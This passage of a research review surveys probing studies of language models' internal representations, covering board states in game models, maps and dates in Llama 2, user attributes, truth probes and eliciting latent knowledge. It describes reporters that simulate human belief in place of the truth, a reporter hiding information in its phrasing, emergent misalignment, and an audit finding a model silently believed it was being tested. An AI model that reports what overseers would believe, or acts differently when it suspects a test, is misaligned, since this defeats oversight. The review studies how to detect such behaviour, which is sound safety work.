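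Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, found a similar gap in networks they trained directly to output the position after each move. Performance on human games mostly leveled off at about 18 million parameters, but the largest networks still differed in performance on random games of the same length. Networks seem to learn shortcuts that work in the positions people usually reach.

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the board their probes find has little effect on the next move in most of their models. They placed their probes at the last layer, which may explain why their result differs from Karvonen's success in deleting pieces. When Karvonen edited only the fifth layer of the 8-layer model, 85.5% of moves were legal on the altered board. Editing only the last layer gave 42.5%, barely more than the 41.0% with no edit. By the last layer, the network has probably already used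 the board to compute its move.

### A collection of local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) raise another objection in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. They argue that the Othello model works out the board by combining many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. For example, if a player places a disc on A4 when there are already discs on B4 and C4, one rule makes the network more likely to treat B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. That is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. The researchers also found 610 individual units that closely match board patterns that make a particular move legal.

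Commenters on the post replied that any fast parallel method would look like this. A game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so it can't update the board one move at a time. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks when it runs.

The reply seems right but incomplete. Local rules explain how the network computes the board, and the editing experiments still show that it uses the result. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a network that first updates its record of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But the network doesn't always need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, it often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer, before the whole board is correct. Changing the board in the activations still changed its predictions in these positions,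 so it may use both the board and a method that doesn't require all of it.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the random-games model gave illegal moves little total probability, although this rose to about 7% near the end of the game. Linear probes on the model's activations could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify how an illegal move broke the rules, such as by placing a disc on an occupied square or moving out of turn. This suggests that the activations contain information about the rules as well as the position, but the study didn't test whether the network uses this information.

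### What does not carry over to prose

A complete transcript of a chess game determines the position on the board, but no collection of sentences determines whether a painkiller works. Researchers can label every square automatically, but to label claims in prose they have to rely on other sources, which may contain the same mistakes as the training text. The test by Vafa and colleagues also needs an exact list of legal continuations, which ordinary language doesn't have. And nobody can produce millions of accurate documents that reflect no author's choices, which would be the equivalent of random legal games.

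Both players can also see the board, so a probe that finds a knight on f3 has found both a fact and something the players believe. Lichess doesn't accept illegal moves, so if a player misremembers where a piece is, the mistake never appears in the transcript as a false statement about the board. These experiments therefore can't show whether a network would follow the facts or the author's beliefs when the two conflict. Overlooked threats come closest to such a conflict, but they concern what might happen next, and the players can still see all the pieces.

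Skill is also a much simpler property than those that distinguish writers. Almost all players are trying to win, and a single number describes fairly well how good they are at it. A writer may know the truth and have a reason to hide it, but a player can't lie with a chess move because a move doesn't state anything.

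## Reading places, dates and authors out of large models

Some facts in ordinary prose are easy to check, such as where a city is or when someone died. Researchers have trained probes to read such facts from large models, and other probes to identify who is writing.

### Maps and timelines in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed the names of places, people and works, as well as news headlines, to base versions of the open Llama 2 models. They saved the activations at the last token of each name and fitted linear probes to predict a latitude and longitude, or a date. The table shows the results on names the probes hadn't seen. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that a probe explains, so always guessing the average would give 0.

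| What the probe predicts | Number of names | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, whole world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location, United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location, New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Publication date, *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

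Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Asking about the location in the prompt also made little difference, so the model seems to retrieve a place's location whenever the name appears. The weak results for New York City fit Dalla Riva's analysis, since the exact position of a local school or bus depot rarely affects what people write.

Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a model might record only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn each country's coordinates from its own training examples and draw a good map that the model doesn't contain. To check, they trained probes with one country left out at a time and tested them on places in that country. For the largest model, the probes put an average of 16% of other places closer to a tested place's true location than the tested place itself. The figure was 7% when the training data included the country, and random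 guessing would give 50%. The probes usually got the missing country's direction right but not its exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents space itself.

### The same map from word counts

The main objection is that counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough map. Li and colleagues count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input, and they use geography as an example of how a world model can fail this condition. They conclude that more work is needed to show that the map in Llama 2 is learned.

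The condition is awkward to apply here, because the input to Llama 2 is just a name and the counts come from the training corpus. One way is to probe the vectors that represent the name's tokens before the network processes them. Another is to probe word vectors that a much simpler program computed from co-occurrence in a separate corpus.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did both with Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. Simple word vectors, averaged over the words in each name, gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Averaging Llama 2's own input vectors gave similar results. Barenholtz also tried a set of vectors with one for each Wikipedia article, which can distinguish London in England from London in Ontario. The table compares results on the names that have an article vector.

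| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude and longitude | Median error, km | R² for year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

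Llama 2 does better than the simpler vectors on places, so its map meets the condition as far as these comparisons go. On years of death, however, its lead in R² over the article vectors is within the margin of error. The article vectors have two advantages. They come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the datasets, and Barenholtz matched each name to the correct article, whereas a language model has to infer which London a text refers to.

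Country membership alone is also enough to produce a high R². Guessing the average location of each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 or 0.97, higher than for any of the models. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama 2's activations that country membership could predict, the R² of a new probe fell to 0.01 or less.

That new probe could still order places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing what simple word vectors could also predict lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Barenholtz emphasizes that the original probe ordered places poorly within countries (0.35 and 0.23), but that probe had to fit the whole world at once, where differences between countries dominate. The new probe's results suggest that Llama 2 contains some geographic detail within countries that simple word vectors lack.

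Earlier studies found smaller gaps between language models and simpler word representations. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) concluded that the language models of the time held little more geographic information than word vectors. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) studied the 18 most common English color words in its data. It fitted a linear map between models' representations of these words and a color space where the distance between two colors matches how different they look to people. Its score subtracts what the same method finds when the colors are shuffled. The language models BERT and ELECTRA scored 0.76 and 0.78, while co-occurrence counts and simple word vectors scored between 0.70 and 0.72.

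### How word counts come to contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why these maps appear. They start from a score for each pair of words, approximately

log(P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j))),

where P(i, j) is how often the two words appear near each other and P(i) and P(j) are how often each appears at all. The score is zero if the words appear together as often as chance would predict. Simple word vectors are arranged so that the dot product of two vectors approximates the score for that pair.

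Suppose that each season scores 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite season. Placing spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1) reproduces every score exactly. The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the program that computed the vectors was not given that order.

Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the score for two words depends only on how far apart they are in time or space, the components of their vectors are waves, and the slowest waves are the largest. Months form a circle and years form an open curve. A linear probe can approximate a date or a latitude by adding up several of these waves. They found the predicted shapes in word vectors and in the activations of large language models.

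This may also explain why probes fail when whole continents are missing from their training data. In Barenholtz's tests, probes on every kind of vector then did worse than guessing the average location. A probe fitted to one part of a wave will usually be wrong about the rest, so the failure isn't strong evidence that the model lacks a map.

In another experiment, Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months appearing together in English Wikipedia. The circle survived, because words like "ski" and "beach" also appear more often with some months than with others. The time of year affects what people write about, and the word vectors recover it from those effects. The word statistics therefore have their structure because of the world, although critics often contrast such statistics with a model of the world. The baseline casts more doubt on how much the network adds to these statistics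 than on whether the map reflects real places and dates.

### Editing a location or a date

Several studies have tested whether models use these maps. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the value of one unit in Llama 2 while the model completed sentences about when a song, a film and a book were written. Changing the value changed the decade the model predicted in all three cases.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the activations of GPT-Neo, a small base model, while it named the country a city is in. Moving the activations away from the city's true location, as measured by a probe, reduced accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero. Moving them toward the true location improved accuracy by only 0.2 points. The researchers suggest the model was already performing close to its best. Large edits can also damage a network in ways unrelated to geography, which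 may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

A more specific test changed Tokyo's location in the model's activations to that of Buenos Aires. A classifier that read the country from the model's last layer then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower ones to Japan and its neighbors. We would expect this if later layers used the location, but the scores changed too little to alter the classifier's answer.

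Results for objects in a described scene are similarly mixed. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), adding the direction for "above" to a model's activations made it answer "above" in all 100 test cases, though the direction might simply make that word more likely. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also changed a model's answers by editing its activations, but the features it found for one kind of spatial problem overlapped little with those for other kinds.

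### Reading the writer

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked language models to guess personal details about 520 Reddit users from their comments. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, including 98% of the time for sex, 86% for location, 78% for age and 63% for income. When a commenter complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this turn. After the researchers used a standard tool to remove place names and other identifying details, it still got 55% of locations right.

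The correct answers were the researchers' own judgments from reading the profiles, so these figures measure agreement with careful human readers. Because the study used prompts instead of probes, it shows that models can infer a great deal about a writer when asked, but not that they do so while predicting ordinary text. The Melbourne example shows how closely the two targets depend on each other, since the model needed a fact about traffic rules to infer where the writer lived.

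In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) probed the activations of the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Their probes identified a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. To test whether the chatbot used this information, they edited its activations to suggest two contrasting users and compared its answers to the same question. Using 30 questions for each attribute, they found that GPT-4 could match the answers to the users in 93% to 100% of cases. In one conversation about traveling to Hawaii, the chatbot initially suggested direct and connecting flights. When its activations were edited to suggest a poorer user, it said there were no direct flights.

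In that example, a model's representation of a person directly changes its statements about the world. The accuracy figures are less convincing, because language models wrote the conversations and were told to make the user's attribute show. The probes may have learned how models portray an older or less educated person. The researchers argue that the probes aren't just detecting the raw text, because accuracy rises in later layers. But they probed the last token of a fixed phrase added to the end of each conversation. That token's activations contain nothing about the user until the network has gathered information from earlier tokens, so accuracy would rise even if the network only averaged the user's words.

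Word statistics are a strong baseline for people as well as places. Barenholtz used simple word vectors to detect 27 emotions in Reddit comments. About 80% of the time, a comment that expressed a given emotion scored higher for it than one that didn't, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the 80% figure by only about one percentage point.

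Newer work on authorship does more to address this problem. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes to tell human writing from AI writing and compared them with four simpler methods, including counts of short word sequences and statistics such as sentence length. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) probed for features of style, such as punctuation and hedging. A short program can count most of these features, so finding them in a network is weak evidence that the network represents an author.

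Gurnee and Tegmark's headlines also provide some evidence about the writing process. A headline's publication date is when someone wrote it, and a probe could predict that date fairly well. But news reports usually appear soon after the events they describe, so the probe may be detecting the date of the event instead.

### Comparing the evidence

| Question | Places and dates | Writers and users |
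|---|---|---|
| Can a probe read it? | Yes, with an R² of about 0.9 for places around the world | Yes, with 94% to 98% accuracy in artificial conversations |
| Does the network use it? | Edits change predicted decades and shift predictions of a country, with mixed results | Edits reliably change advice in one chatbot |
| Does it exceed the word-statistics baseline? | Yes for places, but simple vectors explain much of the result | Unclear for user attributes, and simple vectors do well on emotions |

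There is better evidence that models use information about users than that they use information about places, although the comparison with simpler methods is better for places. The user experiments also used a post-trained chatbot, so they provide weaker evidence about what prediction alone produces.

### A map of places or of what people write about them

Passing the "learned" condition would show that the network contributed to the map, but not what the map represents. Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors were most similar to those of eastern and western places. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to the names of American universities. Spelling depends on the writer, so part of what looks like longitude in simple word vectors is information about who writes about a place.

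Text can contain a readable map of a fictional place. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh, who found that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. Readers can recover Tolkien's invented layout from the book much as they can recover Europe's from other texts.

Barenholtz recommends separating facts from associations by testing places whose locations differ from what their names and neighbors would suggest. For example, Reno is farther west than Los Angeles, although most of Nevada is east of California. A model that represented only which state each city was in would probably place Reno east of Los Angeles.

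Even that test would not separate the facts from what writers believe, since reference books give Reno's location correctly. The problem is worse for the historical figures, some of whom died as early as 1000 BC. The "correct" year for such a person is often an estimate that writers have copied from one another, so a probe that matches it may be recovering the date historians agree on, whether or not it is right.

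## Whether truth probes read the model's view or a speaker's

A probe for a place or a date can't separate the facts from what writers agree on. Truth probes, which researchers train to classify statements on any subject as true or false from a model's activations, have the same problem. A truth probe could correctly classify every statement that people can check and still be detecting what informed people believe, or what the current speaker would say.

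### Two reporters that pass the same test

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group. They imagined a security system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes in camera images and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Suppose a robber will take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. An accurate predictor will predict the misleading picture, so its internal state must somehow reflect the tampering.

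Developers then train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. The reporter could become a direct translator, which would find the diamond's location in the predictor's internal state and put it into human terms. It could also become a human simulator, which would work out what a person would conclude from the predicted video. Christiano and colleagues describe this as the difference between what a person should believe and what they would believe.

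| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and hacks the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

If the training data contains only cases like the top two rows, both reporters have the same loss. If people also mislabel some of those cases, training favors the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes.

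A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. Researchers usually label the training statements, and a probe that detected what a well-informed person would say would match those labels as well as one that detected the model's own record of the facts.

The Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each main family of proposals. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer whether or not someone has hacked the camera. But a reporter could also vary its answers by picking at random among the situations that fit the video. Another was to penalize reporters for using many of the predictor's activations, but predicting what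 a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than working out the truth.

The center wants a method that works even in the worst case, so its counterexamples show only that the proposals aren't guaranteed to work. We have to look at experiments to find out which kind of reporter ordinary training produces.

### Searching for truth without labels

One way to avoid copying people's mistakes is to train a probe without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search for this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They reasoned that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few other features in a network would follow this rule.

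The method turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations on both. It then subtracts the average activations for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average over all questions of

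[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence, because otherwise the probe could achieve a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything. A probe that answers 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that answers 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which group of answers is the true one, so the researchers tried both labelings and reported the more accurate.

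Across five models and ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for favoring one answer, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. In a more relevant test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations seem to have kept information that no longer determined the output. However, the misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models' answers, so this result comes from a single model.

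### Finding Alice's opinion instead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that consistency isn't special to truth. Take any property that a question either has (h = 1) or lacks (h = 0), such as containing an even number of letters. Let the probe answer p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then the two terms of the loss are

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0, and

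min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

The loss can't be negative, so this probe is optimal even though it has nothing to do with truth. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could detect the property or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues tested the method, mainly on Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters.

In one experiment, researchers gave the model movie reviews and used the method to classify each as positive or negative. They then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

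In another experiment, the prompt said that Alice was an expert on reviews and that everyone copied her answers. It then gave a review, followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again chosen at random. The method identified Alice's opinion but failed to classify the review. Two simpler methods that also used no labels gave the same result. Probes trained on correct labels could still classify the reviews, so the activations contained information about the review's sentiment, but Alice's opinion was more prominent.

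The probe seems to have read a speaker's view, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that it might only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the text. It might also have detected how likely the text was, since the answer that agrees with Alice is the most probable continuation if everyone copies her.

A further, better-controlled experiment removed the matching word and found a weaker effect. In the prompt's examples, Alice correctly identified the topics of all texts except those about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. The prompt then ended with a new text on which she had given no opinion. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer about companies and remained accurate on other topics. The other unlabeled methods mostly gave the correct answer on all topics.

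Farquhar and colleagues also tried the Professor Smith instructions on the TruthfulQA questions. The unlabeled methods became more accurate with Chinchilla, and the same instructions without the professor had a similar effect. The researchers object that such instructions are irrelevant to which answers are true. But the instructions are relevant to what an author would write next, so the authors account would predict the change.

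Requiring a probe to satisfy more rules of logic probably wouldn't ensure that it reads the model's view rather than a speaker's. Farquhar and colleagues argue that another person's beliefs would satisfy those rules too, and that representing the beliefs of many groups would help a model predict internet text. An author's beliefs can be consistent with each other and still be false, so a consistency test wouldn't rule them out.

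### A truth direction from labeled statements

Labels prevent a probe from simply finding the most prominent feature. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied the Llama 2 models using simple statements labeled true or false, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine". Their preferred probe subtracts the average activations on false statements from the average on true ones. The difference is a truth direction, and the probe classifies a statement by its position along it.

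Earlier truth probes had failed on sentences containing "not", which suggested that they were detecting something other than truth, possibly how often words such as "Beijing" and "China" appear together. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value but leaves this association unchanged. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the representations of true city statements and true negated ones lay on opposite sides in early layers, as expected if they reflected word association, but on the same side in later layers.

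Probes trained on statements and their opposites also worked better on new subjects. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on the meanings of Spanish words. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly found preliminary evidence that only more capable models have a consistent truth direction. But according to a review in *Not One Belief* (2026), Orgad and colleagues found that signals of truthfulness generalize poorly between datasets.

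Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their probes detected likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and probability was 0.95 for statements about what Spanish words mean and −0.89 for statements about what they don't mean. A probe trained to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of unrelated text did well when truth and probability were positively correlated, but worse than chance on some datasets where they were negatively correlated. The truth direction therefore contains information beyond likelihood.

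Interventions gave weaker evidence than the classification tests that the probes read something other than likelihood. Marks and Tegmark showed the 13-billion-parameter model two statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, then asked it to label another. They measured the effect of editing the model's activations on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels a false statement TRUE as confidently as it does a true one, or the reverse. Moving the activations along a truth direction learned from statements about cities scored 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones, although the test statements were about Spanish words. But the direction learned from likely and unlikely text also scored 0.70 and 0.54, despite being a poor classifier of truth, possibly because likelihood and truth were closely correlated on these statements.

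Neither kind of test separates truth from consensus. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that their direction might represent what most people, or most educated people, believe. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. The majority is right about cities and Spanish vocabulary, so a probe for the facts and a probe for the consensus would classify every statement in the test the same way, as with the two reporters.

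### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created cases where a model's output differs from the truth. They fine-tuned eight open models on 12 sets of questions each. The training answers were correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a systematic error if it contained "Bob". In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Given 41 + 32 = 73, the model should answer "True" for Alice and "False" for Bob. Given 41 + 32 = 83, it should do the reverse.

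The researchers trained probes only on Alice prompts, where the correct answer is also the model's answer, so a probe could have learned to detect either. They then tested the probes on Bob prompts, where the two answers differ. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score about 0.5.

The floor was a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling was a probe for correct answers on Alice prompts. The best method closed 89% of the gap between them. Transfer from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions to the hardest quarter of Bob's was harder. The best probe then closed about 75% of the gap, scoring 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

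These results come from the earliest layer where a probe came close to its best performance on Alice prompts, usually around the middle of the network. Probes on earlier layers detected little. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's output and gave Bob's wrong answers. A natural explanation is that the network first computes the correct answer and then changes it to the one Bob would give. Similarly, in the chess models, editing the board representation worked in a middle layer but had almost no effect in the last one.

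Contrast-consistent search rarely followed the output, but it was less accurate. On Bob's hard questions, it closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when trained on all the questions at once, although working without labels was supposed to be its advantage.

The experiment shows that a probe can recover the correct answer from a model's activations while the model gives a wrong one. This is evidence against a simple version of the authors account, in which the activations contain only what the current speaker would say. However, the models could already add numbers to some extent before fine-tuning on Bob's rule. The fine-tuning also changed relatively few of their parameters, and when the researchers let it change all of them, the best probes recovered less. A base model learns facts and errors from the same text, so it might not separate them as neatly.

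The record might also be of what Alice would answer rather than of the truth. Because she is always right, both would have produced the same results. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers likewise didn't follow the model's output when tested on Alice prompts. This suggests that the activations contain information about both characters' answers at once, as Joshi and colleagues found in their made-up arithmetic. To distinguish a signal for the truth from one for Alice's answers, researchers would need a model in which Alice is sometimes wrong too.

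Some of the prompts also ask directly about belief, such as whether Bob thinks a given city is the capital of a region. If Bob is mistaken, the model's answer is true when it reports his mistaken belief.

### Separating a character's belief from the facts

Newer experiments put the belief and the fact into the same text. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models passages such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They then asked either what color Anna believes the cup is or what color it really is. They studied base models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, which could usually answer both questions after seeing a few examples.

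The researchers looked for small groups of directions in the activations that controlled the answer. To test a group, they copied the activations along those directions from one passage into another and checked whether the answer changed. They found two groups with different functions:

- One group holds the color. Directions found using questions about Anna's belief changed answers about the real cup about 90% as strongly as they could change answers about the belief. So this part of the network doesn't determine whether a color is a belief or a fact.
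- The other acts at the end of the question and selects which color to report. Copying it from a question about a different belief made the model give Anna's color instead of the real one in every case, without bringing over the color from the other passage.

In one model, OLMo-2, removing the directions that select a belief reduced accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero. Removing random directions had little effect.

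The models could also infer beliefs that the text didn't state. In some passages, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them painting. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. Smaller models, with 3 billion parameters, couldn't reliably infer these beliefs.

Whether a truth probe reads the model's view or a speaker's may depend on where researchers place it. In one model, a probe at the color word could perfectly distinguish beliefs from facts, but the directions that controlled the color there did not.

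When the question was just "The cup is", with no mention of Anna or reality, the models gave the real color 75% to 100% of the time. But the real color in these passages is only what the narrator says it is, and the models had no other information about the cup. The experiment therefore compares a character's view with the narrator's. Preferring the narrator's is a convention of storytelling, so the result doesn't clearly support the world account.

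*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) tested whether models would confirm that a user held a stated belief when they could check the claim against what they had learned in training. When the belief was false, models often checked the claim instead, and their attention shifted toward the claim when they did. The size and direction of the effect depended on how the user phrased the belief, and adding one instruction improved accuracy. So the models apparently confused confirming the belief with checking the claim, and their errors don't show that they couldn't represent the user's belief.

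Speakers can also affect the truth signal itself. *Not One Belief* cites an experiment in which two language models worked together in a dialogue, and an assertion by one shifted the other's internal representation of whether a proposition was true. The shift could mean that the signal follows the speaker, or that the model updated its own estimate of the facts, as a good predictor should when a reliable partner tells it something. A better test would use a partner the model has reason to distrust.

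*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closest to testing truth against consensus. In its experiments, the direction that separates claims people of a past era believed from other false claims was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. But modern writers know that those claims are false, so the current consensus still agrees with the facts. To distinguish truth from current consensus, researchers would need claims that nearly everyone accepted when the training data was collected and that later evidence overturned. A probe for the facts could do better than the consensus on these claims only if the training text already contained clues that most writers had missed.

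### Translating activations into words

A truth probe can be used to answer only one question at a time, while newer tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. AI developers have practical reasons to want these newer tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output may become less effective for catching problems. At Anthropic, where Lindsey works, investigations of unwanted model behavior also often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

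*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces such a tool, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns activations into a description, and the other reconstructs the activations from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The descriptions became more informative during training, and they revealed facts about users that the model could infer from context, such as their occupation.

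A description such as "the drug works" is still ambiguous, because it could refer to the network's record of the drug, the author's opinion or the topic of the passage. Training rewards any wording that helps the second copy reconstruct the activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The Alignment Research Center considered a very similar proposal in its contest, to reward a reporter when another model could use the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's activations. The center objected that a reporter could convey information through its phrasing, so the reconstruction could succeed even if the plain meaning of the answers was wrong.

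In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested, though its output didn't mention it. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, which makes it less likely that the tool's descriptions were invented. But the findings could still mean either that the network classified the document as an artificial scenario or that it represented the assistant character as suspecting a test.

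Quirky models would offer a more direct check. If the probe results are right, a description of the middle layers should contain the correct answer to a sum that Bob gets wrong. If the description also named Alice as the person who would give that answer, it would look more like a record of a speaker's view than of the model's own.

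## What happens to truth signals when a model plays a character

The experiments with quirky models couldn't separate the facts from Alice's beliefs, because she was always right. A better test is to have a model speak as someone with false beliefs. Like most educated people in 1882, Charles Darwin would have said that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. If the model's truth signal tracks the facts, as the world account predicts, it should still mark that claim as false when the model plays Darwin. On the authors account, the signal should change to match Darwin's beliefs.

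Two studies from 2026 ran tests of this kind, and their results look contradictory. The signal hardly moved when the model took on a character in one study, but it reversed after a few turns of conversation in the other.

### Historical figures with outdated beliefs

Sturgeon, Africa and Black, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they generated 120 false claims that the character would have believed. They matched these by topic with 120 false claims that the character would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. The two sets therefore differ in whether the character would have believed the claims, but not in whether the claims are true.

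The lightest ways to create a character were a descriptive prompt and a list of biographical questions and answers. A heavier method fine-tuned the model on 300 answers written in character. The heaviest, Open Character Training, trains a model to prefer the character's responses to the model's own, then trains it on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

For comparison, the researchers also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of harmful material makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. They produced it by training Llama 3.3 70B on bad medical advice.

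They rescaled the truth probe's readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also put a false claim in the model's mouth, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and recorded whether the model defended it. In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Movement of false claims toward "true" | Defended when challenged | Later answer consistent with the claim |
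|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on in-character answers, the model sounded like Darwin but gave up his beliefs easily. When challenged about the aether, it replied, still in character, that it was not a physicist and should not have spoken so confidently. This fits the world account, since the training changed what the model said much more than it changed the truth signal.

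The movements in the table are not fully comparable. The 0.28 is for denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the other two figures are for claims the characters would have believed. Elsewhere in the paper, the 0.124 appears as the movement of those claims relative to the matched falsehoods, read at layer 30. In a separate check, the original probe could not distinguish true from false statements in chat format around that layer, but it did well at layer 56, where the figure corresponding to 0.124 is 0.201.

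### Falsehoods the character would believe

Nearly all the readings fell when the model took on a role, but with all four methods, falsehoods that the character would believe scored consistently less false than the matched ones. With a descriptive prompt, the raw probe score fell by 0.91 for the believed falsehoods and by 1.88 for the matched ones. This difference might suggest that the signal partly follows the character's beliefs. However, the score also fell by 1.61 for true claims that the character would have accepted, and it should have stayed the same if the signal simply followed those beliefs.

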